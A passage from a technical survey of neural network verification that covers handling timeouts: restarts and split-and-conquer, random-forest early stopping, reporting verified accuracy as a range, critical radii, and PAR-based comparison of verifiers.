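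After a thousand failed starts of an attack, another thousand are unlikely to help much. Trying a different attack or searching smaller regions is a better use of the time.

### Splitting a slow subproblem

Split-and-conquer also stops slow runs, but then divides the problem instead of starting it again. Wu and colleagues built it into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The method works as follows:

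1. Divide the query into as many parts as there are processors, and give each part a time limit.
2. If a part turns out to contain a counterexample, stop and report the query as violated.
3. If a part reaches its limit, divide it into four and give each new part 1.5 times as long.
4. If every part is proved, report the query as robust.

The first time limit, in seconds, is a tenth of the number of neurons in the network. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, the limits are 30 seconds, then 45, then 67.5. The parts get smaller as their limits grow, so the method eventually finishes if the splits are exhaustive and the solver is complete.

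Wu and colleagues prove that on a robust query, fewer than a quarter of the calls to the solver time out. With a single starting problem, if t calls time out and each leads to four more, there are 4t + 1 calls in total, so t is less than a quarter of them. This limits the share of calls that are wasted, but not the share of time. If a call times out after 30 seconds and its four parts take 5 seconds each, the timeout is one call in five but takes 60% of the time.

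Whether the method works depends on the choice of split. Wu and colleagues observed that, for many splits, one or even both halves took as long to solve as the original problem. They compared a sequential version of Marabou on one core with two parallel versions on eight cores, under a one-hour time limit.

| Robust queries answered | One core, no division | Eight cores, dividing the input box | Eight cores, dividing by neuron signs |
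|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 101 | 130 | 125 |
| TinyTaxiNet (aircraft position) | 141 | 110 | 147 |
| MNIST (digits) | 140 | 78 | 181 |

On the two image benchmarks, dividing the input box made the results worse even with eight times as many cores. Those networks have between 128 and 2,048 inputs, and narrowing the range of one input fixes the signs of few neurons. The gains in the table come from both splitting and extra hardware, so they don't show how much split-and-conquer would help on one core.

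### Running several seeds at once

Different seeds can also run in parallel. If the runs are independent, the chance that all k of them are unfinished at time t is S(t)^k, where S(t) is the survival function for one query across seeds. In the example at the start of this section, if the spread is within queries, five machines would answer a query within 200 seconds with probability 67%. One machine that restarts every 200 seconds would need 1,000 seconds to reach the same probability.

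Total computing time is the same in both cases, so running seeds in parallel is useful mainly when someone needs one answer quickly. On a large benchmark, the extra machines could work on other queries instead. Two runs on the same GPU would also slow each other down.

A second verifier may help more than a second seed. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the greedy version of Oliva left 151 of 690 queries unsolved. One randomized run of Oliva solved 11 of these, α,β-CROWN solved 23 and NeuralSAT solved 30, even though the last two solved far fewer queries overall. More seeds might close this gap, but only if different runs of Oliva miss different queries, which is what the seed test measures.

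Split-and-conquer instead gives each machine its own part of the problem. Wu and colleagues found that the running time on five difficult ACAS Xu queries fell steadily as they added workers, up to more than a hundred. Splitting can speed up a proof even if every seed takes equally long, provided that the parts are easier than the original problem and similar in difficulty.

### Which method to try

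The seed test suggests which method to try first.

| Result on the unsolved queries | What to try |
|---|---|
| Some seeds find a counterexample quickly and others time out | Restart the search with new seeds, or run seeds in parallel |
| No seed finds a counterexample, and the attack has made few starts | More attack starts, then a different attack |
| Some split orders give a proof in less than half the time of others | A few restarts, keeping learned clauses if the verifier has them |
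| Every seed finishes, in about the same time | A longer limit, or split-and-conquer on several machines |
| No seed finishes, even with a much longer limit | Another verifier or way of splitting, or giving up on the query |

An unsolved query could be either robust or violated, and the verifier has to choose a method without that information. A sensible compromise is to run the standard search first and reserve the last part of the time limit for a new seed, a different attack or another verifier. On the second hundred CIFAR-100 queries, vibecheck found its last answer after 68 seconds, so using the final 20 of its 100 seconds this way would not have lost any answers.

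## Stopping runs that are likely to time out

Stopping a run early loses no result if the run would have timed out anyway. How much time this can save depends on how much of the total running time is spent on unsolved queries. Kaulen and colleagues ran three verifiers on up to eleven benchmarks, with a limit of ten minutes per query. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks. The fourth column is the number of unsolved queries times ten minutes, which assumes that each ran to the limit.

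| Benchmark | Queries | Unsolved | Unsolved × 10 minutes (GPU-hours) | Total time used (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (vision transformer) | 500 | 249 | 41.5 | 41.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 139 | 23.2 | 24.73 |
| ResNet 2B (CIFAR-10) | 703 | 84 | 14.0 | 15.16 |
| 8x100 (digits) | 947 | 180 | 30.0 | 41.32 |
| 5x100 (digits) | 960 | 92 | 15.3 | 31.44 |
| Conv Small (digits) | 980 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.26 |
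| Conv Big (digits) | 929 | 11 | 1.8 | 1.50 |

By this estimate, unsolved queries took 99% of the time on ViT but only about half on 5x100, where α,β-CROWN averaged more than a minute on the queries it solved.

The assumption that unsolved runs last the full time limit fails for Conv Big. Its eleven unsolved runs would have taken 1.8 hours at full length, but the whole benchmark took only 1.5 hours, so some of them must have ended early. Stopping rules save less time on runs that end early. Across the other ten benchmarks, unsolved runs account for 287 of 324 GPU-hours, or 89%, by the same calculation.

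### A prediction every ten seconds

The method of Kaulen and colleagues pauses the verifier every ten seconds and estimates the probability that the query will still be unsolved at 600 seconds. If the estimate is above a threshold θ, the method ends the run and counts the query as unsolved. Otherwise, the verifier resumes.

The estimate uses static and dynamic features. Static features stay fixed during the search and include the network's margin on the original image, the smallest margin the adversarial attack reached, the first bounds and the number of unstable neurons. Dynamic features track the search, such as the number of branches, the share already proved, the current bounds, the depth of the tree and the time the latest batch took on the GPU.

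A random forest uses these features to estimate the probability of a timeout. It consists of 200 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of earlier runs, and the probability is the share of trees that predict a timeout. With θ = 0.99, the setting in the main experiments, at least 199 trees must predict a timeout before a run is stopped. Each ten-second checkpoint has its own forest, because a thousand open branches indicate a different chance of a timeout after ten seconds than after five minutes. Training one forest takes about a sixth of a second.

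Random forests had already worked well for other solvers. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), they gave the best predictions for SAT solvers and for the most varied set of mixed-integer problems.

For α,β-CROWN, the most useful features were the number of subproblems, the number already bounded and the current lower bound. The number of unstable neurons mattered little, even though it limits the depth of the search tree. Kaulen and colleagues suggest this was because 600 seconds was too short to build the whole tree.

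Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, also found that the share of unstable neurons does not reliably predict timeouts. They tested five verifiers, mostly on queries built to be robust, and this share had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin was sensitive to only a few inputs. They rejected parameter count as a measure of difficulty because it does not separate easy large networks from hard small ones.

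### What early stopping saved

Kaulen and colleagues tested the method by simulating it on their recorded runs. They split each benchmark into five parts and tested the method on each part after training the forests on the other four. On average, the method cut running time by 64%. Among queries still running after the first ten seconds, it correctly flagged 84% of timeouts and wrongly flagged 5% of solvable queries.

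| Benchmark (α,β-CROWN) | Full runs (GPU-hours) | With early stopping (GPU-hours) | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 41.86 | 1.94 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.73 | 4.91 | 1 |
| ResNet 2B | 15.16 | 4.30 | 0 |
| 8x100 | 41.32 | 17.86 | 1 |
| 5x100 | 31.44 | 21.97 | 0 |
| Conv Small | 1.26 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Conv Big | 1.50 | 1.01 | 0 |

On ViT, the unsolved runs lasted about 23 seconds on average instead of 600. The 64% average weights all benchmarks equally, whether they take one hour or 90. Total time across all verifiers and benchmarks fell by 77%, from 1,072 GPU-hours to 242, and 41 of the 13,348 answers were lost.

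A lower threshold θ saves more time but loses more answers. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN lost 18 answers and took 1.02 hours with θ = 0.5, and lost five and took 2.07 hours with θ = 0.9. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 thus recovered 13 answers, at about five extra minutes each. Raising it to 0.99 recovered four more, at about 43 extra minutes each. Running every query to the limit recovered the last one but took almost 20 more hours. Whoever runs the benchmark can compare these times with the time needed to get an answer on new queries.

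König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, reports the same study with slightly different figures, including 85% of timeouts recognized and 2.00 hours on ViT.

### When the training runs are too uniform

The ten answers lost on Conv Small probably come from a flaw in the simulation. α,β-CROWN left only one of the 980 queries unsolved, so one of the five training sets contained no timeouts. Suppose the forests trained on that set flagged all eleven of their test queries, the one timeout and ten solvable ones, and the forests trained on the other four sets flagged nothing. The first group would be right about one query in eleven, and the rest would always be right. Averaged over the five tests, accuracy would be 0.82 and the false alarm rate 0.20, which match the published values.

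A likely cause is that a forest trained on a single outcome gives that outcome a probability of 100%, which the program then treated as the probability of a timeout. A stricter threshold would not help, and the method lost ten answers at both θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.99. A simple safeguard is to stop no runs until the training runs include a reasonable number of timeouts.

Stopping runs early also works poorly when there are too few slow successes. On the Marabou benchmark (the 500 image queries from the first section), each verifier solved only 11 to 15 queries after the first ten seconds. For VeriNet, a verifier that solves linear programs on CPU cores, the forests wrongly flagged 53% of these slow successes as likely timeouts, losing eight answers.

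The forests would probably need retraining to work on a different network or machine. Kaulen and colleagues trained and tested separately for each verifier and benchmark, always on the same type of GPU. A faster GPU would process more branches in ten seconds, which would change some of the most important features. A different time limit would also change which runs count as timeouts.

### Predicting the running time itself

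Predicting how long a query will take is harder than predicting whether it will time out. Kaulen and colleagues tried to predict running times from the features at ten seconds. The rank correlation between predicted and actual times (1 means the order is exactly right) was 0.95 for α,β-CROWN on 5x100 but only 0.15 for VeriNet on the Marabou benchmark. They concluded that the predictions did not generalize well enough to be useful.

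An earlier attempt had even less success. In *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, Kareem (2023) studied 10,000 queries on a small digit classifier, using four configurations of the Gurobi solver. Features of the mixed-integer program that encodes each query predicted running times too poorly for choosing a configuration per query to improve on always using the single best one. When Kareem gave the selection program the true running times instead, it chose almost perfectly, so the poor result was due to the features.

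Those features did distinguish robust from violated queries with 98% accuracy once Kareem had removed the timeouts. This doesn't help much in deciding when to stop, because an unsolved query could be either.

Rough estimates can still be useful for planning a search. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels. The verifier samples subproblems to estimate the total time for each of several ways to split the query, then uses the one with the shortest estimate. A bad estimate makes this search slower, but in a stopping rule it can lose an answer.

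### Would a shorter limit do as well?

A shorter time limit also reduces the time spent on runs that time out, and needs no training. Kaulen and colleagues compared their method only with the full 600 seconds, but their counts of late answers allow a comparison with a ten-second limit. Their method never stops a run before ten seconds, so the ten-second limit uses no more GPU time than their method does at any threshold. The table shows answers lost, with GPU-hours in parentheses. Oval, a third verifier, works much like α,β-CROWN.

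| Benchmark and verifier | 10-second limit | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv Big, α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 (0.17) | 1 (0.31) | 0 (1.01) |
| Conv Big, Oval | 19 | 14 (0.77) | 4 (2.16) | 1 (6.36) |
| Conv Big, VeriNet | 70 | 22 (1.81) | 1 (2.66) | 0 (5.48) |
| Marabou, α,β-CROWN | 11–15 | 5 (1.07) | 1 (1.69) | 1 (2.47) |
| Marabou, Oval | 11–15 | 11 (1.03) | 4 (1.63) | 2 (4.97) |
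| Marabou, VeriNet | 14–15 | 14 (0.97) | 11 (2.21) | 8 (6.36) |

The short limit is good enough for α,β-CROWN on Conv Big, where it loses only one of 918 answers. It loses 70 of VeriNet's answers on the same benchmark, but the forests keep nearly all of those.

A fairer comparison would use a plain limit with the same total running time as the forests. For VeriNet on Conv Big, a limit of about 90 seconds would take roughly as long in total as the forests at θ = 0.9, which took 2.66 hours. The 70 late answers took less than a minute each on average, so this limit would have kept many of them, though perhaps not as many as the forests did. Anyone with a log of full-length runs can do this comparison in a spreadsheet before training anything.

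Short limits work best when even the slowest answers come well before the timeout. Troxell and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on 22 robust queries about polynomial networks, with a limit of 360 seconds. Together they produced 27 proofs, all within 46 seconds, and timed out 17 times. A 50-second limit would have kept every proof and cut the time spent on timeouts from 102 minutes to 14.

Some researchers simply choose a short limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check explanations of how networks work, allows 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. In its main results, 1% to 5% of queries timed out, depending on the dataset.

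A shorter limit can also change how the verifier works. On 5x100 and 8x100, α,β-CROWN spends the first 40% of its time limit, or 240 of 600 seconds, on mixed-integer programming. If that share stays the same, a 100-second limit would leave 40 seconds for this stage, and the verifier might no longer find some answers that it originally found in under 100 seconds. Early stopping avoids this problem because the verifier's own time limit is still set to 600 seconds.

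### Using a stopping rule

The published savings exclude the time spent on training runs, which have to go to the full time limit. On ViT, training on 400 queries would take about 33.5 GPU-hours. Early stopping would then reduce the time for the other 100 queries from 8.4 hours to 0.4, a saving of only 19% over the whole benchmark. With 10,000 similar queries and the same 400 training runs, the total would fall from about 837 hours to 71. The method is therefore worth using for large test sets or repeated runs on one network, but rarely for a single small benchmark.

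For a large enough job, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Run a random sample of queries to the full limit, recording the features every ten seconds.
2. Estimate how much time the unsolved runs used. If it is a small share, stop here.
3. Find the plain limit that would have lost an acceptable number of answers, and what it would have cost.
4. Train the forests on part of the sample and test them on the rest at several thresholds. Use them only if they clearly beat the plain limit.
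5. On the remaining queries, let a random selection of flagged runs continue to the full limit, to check for false alarms.
6. Record every other flagged run as "stopped early" rather than as a timeout, and retrain after any change of network, verifier, machine or time limit.

If 60 flagged runs continue to the time limit and none finishes, the true share of flagged runs that would have finished is probably below 5%. With a 600-second limit, this check takes up to ten GPU-hours. In a survival plot, a run that was stopped early should count as unfinished up to the full limit, like a run in which the verifier gave up.

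Early stopping can also distort comparisons between networks. With θ = 0.5, α,β-CROWN lost 28 answers on 5x100 and one on Conv Big, both tested on the first 1,000 digit images. If all the lost answers were proofs, verified accuracy would fall by 2.8 percentage points for 5x100 and 0.1 for Conv Big. Ranking networks therefore requires a high threshold, or full-length runs where two networks are close in verified accuracy.

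Stopping a run early does not improve a verifier's score in VNN-COMP. Each query has its own time limit, so a verifier cannot use the time it saves on one query to earn points on another, and Ladner and colleagues gave no bonus for speed in 2026. Outside competitions, the saved time can go to new queries, restarts or a second verifier.

The time saved can also go towards retrying the stopped queries. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, reused information from earlier solutions when the radius, the image or the network changed. This shortened most runs and solved some queries that had timed out when the solver started from scratch. A query that seems likely to time out in one run may therefore become solvable once the verifier has answered a similar one.

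## Reporting verified accuracy when queries time out

Verified accuracy counts every unsolved query as a failure, so it never credits a network with unproven robustness. But the figure depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network. Reporting the unsolved queries separately gives a range for the network's robust accuracy instead of a single figure.

Suppose a network misclassifies M of the n images in a test set. On the rest, the verifier proves R queries robust, finds counterexamples for V and leaves U unsolved, so M + R + V + U = n. The true robust accuracy A is the share of all n images that the network classifies correctly and on which it really is robust. Each unsolved query is either robust or violated, so

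R/n ≤ A ≤ (R + U)/n

The left-hand side is the verified accuracy. A equals this lower bound if every unsolved query is violated, and equals the right-hand side if every unsolved query is robust. A longer time limit can narrow the range from both ends, because new proofs raise the lower bound and new counterexamples reduce the upper bound.

Both bounds assume that the verifier's answers are correct. Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network on them. The organizers of VNN-COMP 2026 did this with a fixed version of the software that runs the networks, and they separately classified counterexamples that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Proofs are much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. A false proof can push the lower bound above the true accuracy,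 and a longer time limit would not correct that error.

### Two networks in an unknown order

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows how wide the range can be. Certified training is training that makes a network's robustness easier to prove. The benchmark's 60 queries come from a much larger set of runs, and the table covers that full set. In those runs, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and Wide CNN-7 has wider layers.

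| Images and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Verified | Unsolved | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
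| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At radius 2/255, CNN-7's verified accuracy is 5.76 percentage points higher than Wide CNN-7's, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. If all the queries that were neither proved nor timed out were violated, α,β-CROWN found 1,092 counterexamples for CNN-7 and 1,076 for Wide CNN-7. Wide CNN-7's verified accuracy is lower because more of its queries timed out, and there is no sign that it is easier to attack.

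The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, but only slightly at radius 8/255. At that radius, even if none of CNN-7's unsolved queries were robust, at least two-thirds of Wide CNN-7's would have to be for Wide CNN-7 to be ahead.

Establishing that CNN-7 has the higher robust accuracy at 2/255 would take more than 857 further results in its favour, counting both proofs for CNN-7 and counterexamples for Wide CNN-7. Establishing the opposite would take more than 1,234 results in favour of Wide CNN-7. Estimating robust accuracy from a random sample would take far fewer. If a longer time limit or a second verifier could resolve 100 randomly chosen timeouts from Wide CNN-7, the share of proofs among them would estimate its robust accuracy to within about 1.4 points, not counting the sampling error in the test images.

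### What each convention assumes

Some reports drop unsolved queries from the total instead of counting them as failures. For the two networks at radius 2/255, this gives verified accuracies of 66.04/93.42 = 70.69% and 60.28/85.67 = 70.36%, which shrinks the gap between them from 5.76 points to 0.33.

Dropping the timeouts amounts to assuming that unsolved queries are robust as often as all the other images, including the misclassified ones, which can't time out because the original image is already a counterexample. A better comparison uses only the correctly classified images. Among those that α,β-CROWN resolved, CNN-7 was robust on 85.8% and Wide CNN-7 on 84.9%. Applying these shares to the unsolved queries reverses the order of the two networks.

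| Treatment of unsolved queries | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| None is robust | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Robust as often as all other images | 70.69% | 70.36% |
| Robust as often as other correctly classified images | 71.69% | 72.44% |
| All are robust | 72.62% | 74.61% |

If the same share of unsolved queries is robust for both networks, Wide CNN-7 leads whenever that share is above 74%. The share could well be that high. Attacks find most counterexamples early, so the remaining queries are more often robust than those answered in the first few seconds. But some queries that time out are not robust, probably including query 39 of this benchmark, for which vibecheck found a counterexample.

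The running-time log provides a rough check on estimates of how many timeouts are robust. If nine in ten of the answers that arrive between 100 and 1,000 seconds are proofs of robustness, it is reasonable to estimate that most timeouts are robust too. This is still an extrapolation, so the estimate should accompany the range, not replace it.

### Timeouts compared with other sources of error

Verified accuracy also has sampling error, because the test set is a sample. With 10,000 images and a verified accuracy of 66%, the standard error is 0.47 points, so a 95% interval extends about 0.9 points each way. Timeouts add a range of 6.58 points for CNN-7 and 14.33 for Wide CNN-7, and testing more images wouldn't narrow either range. Adding sampling error at both ends widens CNN-7's range to about 65.1–73.5%.

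At radius 8/255, timeouts and sampling contribute similar amounts of uncertainty. Timeouts leave a range of 1.3 points, and the sampling interval extends about 0.9 points each way. With only 100 test images, sampling error can reach ten points each way and would usually matter more than the timeouts.

Retraining the network adds variation. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a small network on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All ten classified about 99.5% of the test images correctly. But when α,β-CROWN checked 100 images per network at radius 0.007, it proved an average of 54.3% robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks.

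That radius lies where the curve is steepest. The average share proved fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a difference of about 0.001 between networks in the radius they tolerate would produce most of the spread. On a second set of networks, which detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was around six points at most radii. Chance differences on individual images could account for up to five of those points.

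Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in each was between 2 and 10 points. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. The missing intervals are a problem, but this conclusion goes too far, because they trained their own networks with ordinary methods, while many of the surveyed papers use methods designed for robustness. Kaulen and colleagues, in their study of certified training, retrained networks with three seeds each and found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points.

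Some of the spread between seeds could also come from timeouts. Le and Cao count only proofs, and their results table has no column for unsolved queries, so a network that is slow to verify looks the same as one that is easy to attack. They chose a five-minute limit because the number of queries α,β-CROWN answered in the 2025 competition levelled off at about that time. But the competition caps total time, so most of its benchmarks have to use shorter limits, which would make the count level off regardless of how many more queries could be solved with more time.

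### Different papers, different limits

Published verified accuracies often come from different verifiers with different time limits. Earlier papers on certified training used Oval or MN-BaB, and some allowed 1,000 seconds per query. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for their main networks but 300 seconds for handwritten digits and for a comparison of network sizes.

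On the digits, Kaulen and colleagues' network trained with MTL-IBP, one of the leading methods, reached a verified accuracy of 93.73%, compared with 93.90% in an earlier study with the longer limit of 1,000 seconds. The difference is 17 images out of 10,000. Kaulen and colleagues expect that the longer limit would have raised their result, so the difference is weak evidence about which network is better.

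A time limit also allows different amounts of work on different machines. In the experiments with a 1,000-second limit, α,β-CROWN's batch size, the number of subproblems it bounds at once, was set as high as the GPU's memory allowed, which was 1,024 for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 but 512 for the wide version. A GPU with less memory would do less work in the same time.

How much the time limit matters depends on the training method. The next table shows four networks that Kaulen and colleagues retrained with published settings for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The first column of results was computed with only CROWN's fast bounds, without branching. The second gives adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

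| Training method | Proved by CROWN alone | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% |

IBP and CROWN-IBP train a network directly on fast bounds, so those bounds work well on it. SABR and MTL-IBP combine such bounds with adversarial examples, which leaves more for branch and bound to prove. IBP and CROWN-IBP therefore look better when CROWN is the only verifier. But the verified accuracy of the original MTL-IBP network rose from 51.35% with fast bounds to 63.24% with a complete verifier. The IBP and CROWN-IBP networks in the table could not reach 63.24% with any time limit, because attacks already succeed on too many of their images.

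The order changes much less at radius 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues ranked each method's best networks by CROWN's result and again by complete verification. The rank correlation was between 0.84 and 1 for all four methods. At 2/255 it ranged from 0.33 for MTL-IBP to 0.85 for CROWN-IBP, though each figure is based on only about ten networks.

### The same networks at several limits

Kaulen and colleagues also compared Pareto fronts for the same networks at several time limits. A network is on the front if no other network beats it on both ordinary and verified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds recovered most of the networks on the fronts found with 1,000 seconds, while TinyImageNet required a limit of 250 seconds.

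| Images and method | Shorter limit | Hours at the shorter limit | Hours at 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2/255), MTL-IBP | 100 s | 208 | 1,311 |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255), SABR | 100 s | 227 | 1,585 |
| TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP | 250 s | 119 | 208 |
| TinyImageNet, SABR | 250 s | 445 | 888 |

The paper describes the saving on CIFAR-10 as more than tenfold, but these totals give a factor of six or seven.

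The totals also give a rough estimate of how many queries were unfinished. The first row covers ten networks, or 100,000 queries. The last 900 seconds of the limit account for 1,104 hours, so an average of about 4,400 queries, or 4.4%, were still running during that time. Because this number can only fall over time, at least 4.4% were unfinished at 100 seconds and at most 4.4% at 1,000 seconds. By the same calculation for the first 100 seconds, at most 7.5% were unfinished at 100 seconds.

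Longer time limits raised verified accuracy but mostly left the shape of the fronts unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend short limits for finding good training settings and long ones for final results. They also argue that research should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, rather than for a few more proofs from ever longer limits.

Their evidence supports using short time limits to compare networks of the same size. They warn that a short limit may favour smaller networks when sizes differ. Even 1,000 seconds may be too short for such a comparison, since 14.33% of queries for Wide CNN-7 remained unsolved.

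### When leaving out timeouts does little harm

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* excludes timeouts from its robustness figures. The study looks for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its output. It compares circuits chosen by testing sample inputs with circuits that a verifier has proved to stay close to the full network throughout a region around each input. A circuit counts as robust if the verifier proves that it stays close in this way, and the figures include only batches of inputs for which the verifier reached an answer on the sample-based circuit.

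The published percentages and timeout rates are enough to recover the counts for the sample-based circuits.

| Images | Batches | Robust | Timed out | Published figure | Range with timeouts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46 | 1 | 46.5% | 46–47% |
| MNIST | 100 | 19 | 1 | 19.2% | 19–20% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 129 | 35 | 2 | 27.6% | 27.1–28.7% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 100 | 9 | 5 | 9.5% | 9–14% |

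The circuits found with the verifier were robust on 100% of the batches counted, so the conclusion holds even if every timeout was robust. A comparison between two sample-based methods on TaxiNet would be less reliable, because the result could rise from 9% to 14% if the five timeouts were robust. In further TaxiNet tests with other tolerances, the average timeout rate rose to 8.6%.

It is therefore fairly safe to leave out timeouts when their share of queries is small compared with the difference being measured. The comparison of CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255 does not meet this condition, since 14.33% of one network's queries are unsolved and the lead is only 5.76 points.

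### Critical radii

The choice of radius can affect a ranking as much as the choice of time limit. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues don't fix a radius in advance but look for each image's critical radius, the largest radius at which the network is still robust. The distribution of these radii over many images is a robustness distribution. The share of correctly classified images with a critical radius of at least ε is the robust accuracy at ε among those images.

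Which of two of their digit classifiers is more robust depends on the radius. At radius 0.012, net was robust on 100% of training images and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At radius 0.04, net was robust on only 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%.

A binary search finds the critical radius on a grid of 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399. A proof at one radius also holds at all smaller ones, and a counterexample also works at all larger ones, so each answer rules out part of the grid. Bosman and colleagues ran two queries at a time and cancelled one if the other's answer made it unnecessary. Compared with one query at a time, this cut the average wait per image from 9,781 seconds to 6,717 but raised processor time from 10,162 seconds to 12,750.

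A timeout breaks this search because it doesn't rule out any radius. Suppose the verifier proves robustness at 0.003, times out at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a counterexample at 0.009. The critical radius lies between 0.003 and 0.009. Bosman and colleagues record the lower end of this range and call its width, here 0.006, the verification gap. Plotting the robustness distribution with the lower ends and again with the upper ends gives the same bounds on robust accuracy as before, but at every radius.

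With a time limit of one hour per query, the intervals were narrow for 12 ordinary digit classifiers, and timeouts or other failures widened them for only 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and image. Narrow intervals were much harder to obtain for larger networks and for networks with adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Images with a failure inside the interval | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
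| relu_4_1024 (digits) | ordinary | 19% | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 (digits) | adversarial (PGD) | 31% | 0.003 |
| convSmall (digits) | ordinary | 76% | 0.012 |
| convSmall (digits) | adversarial (PGD) | 98% | 0.037 |
| GTSRB_7_1024 (road signs) | ordinary | 63% | 0.010 |
| GTSRB_7_1024 (road signs) | adversarial (PGD) | 85% | 0.029 |

The smallest possible gap is 0.002 for the digits and about 0.004 for the road signs. Using only the lower ends can understate the benefit of adversarial training, because adversarially trained networks often have wider gaps. Bosman and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why some of their convolutional networks showed no clear improvement. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the verifier answered no queries for 62% of the images, and they left that network out of the analysis.

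Publishing the intervals is safer than using a fitted curve to fill in the missing radii. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 ordinary digit classifiers, but the test is weak with only about 96 images per network, and the log-normal did not fit the results for several of the other networks.

### A reporting template

The CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255 show what a complete report would contain. The entries for hardware and verifier version are blank because the published description of the benchmark doesn't give them.

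| Item | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misclassified | 1,646 | 1,463 |
| Proved robust | 6,604 | 6,028 |
| Violated | 1,092 | 1,076 |
| Unsolved | 658 | 1,433 |
| Range for robust accuracy | 66.04–72.62% | 60.28–74.61% |
| Time limit per query | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |
| Verifier and settings | α,β-CROWN, standard | α,β-CROWN, standard |
| Verifier version | – | – |
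| GPU, processor cores, batch size | – | – |
| Range at 10, 100 and 300 s | – | – |

The report should split unsolved queries into timeouts, crashes, early give-ups and runs ended by a stopping rule. It should also state how the test images were chosen and whether anyone used them to tune training. Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning on the test set. When they tuned on separate images instead, results at radius 2/255 were worse for every method.

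Filling in the last row takes no extra runs if the log has a time for every answer and the verifier doesn't adapt its search to the time limit L. The lower bound is the number of proofs found by time L divided by n. The upper bound is one minus the share of images that the network misclassifies or for which the verifier has found a counterexample by time L. Plotting both bounds against L shows whether the range is still narrowing at the final limit.

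Publishing the result and time for each image lets other researchers retry only the unsolved queries and combine proofs from several verifiers. A paper with room for only one line can still give both bounds and the time limit instead of the usual single percentage, as in "66.0% verified, at most 72.6%, with 1,000 seconds per query."

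## Comparing verifiers when some runs are cut off

A verifier that answers more queries often has a higher average running time, because the extra answers tend to be slow. For example, Davis and colleagues ran Marabou on 120 queries from NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per query. They compared Marabou's usual rule for choosing a neuron to split, called pseudo-impact, with a version that first tries splits on ten candidate neurons, two levels deep, near the top of the search tree.

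| Measure | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Queries solved | 82 | 94 |
| Mean time on solved queries | 149.9 s | 238.1 s |
| Mean with timeouts counted as 1,800 s | 672 s | 577 s |
| PAR-2 | 1,242 s | 967 s |

The first two rows are the published results, and the other two follow from them. PAR stands for penalized average runtime. With N queries, a time limit L and a penalty factor c,

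PAR-c = (total time on solved queries + c × L × number unsolved) / N

PAR-2 therefore counts each unsolved query as 3,600 seconds here, and PAR-1 is the mean in the third row.

Lookahead looks worse only on the mean time for solved queries. The two means cover different sets of queries, so comparing them can't show whether lookahead slowed anything down. Suppose the 94 solved queries include the original 82. If lookahead took as long as before on those 82, the 12 newly solved queries averaged 841 seconds and account for the whole increase in the mean. But the published figures are also consistent with lookahead averaging anywhere from about 10 to 273 seconds on the original 82.

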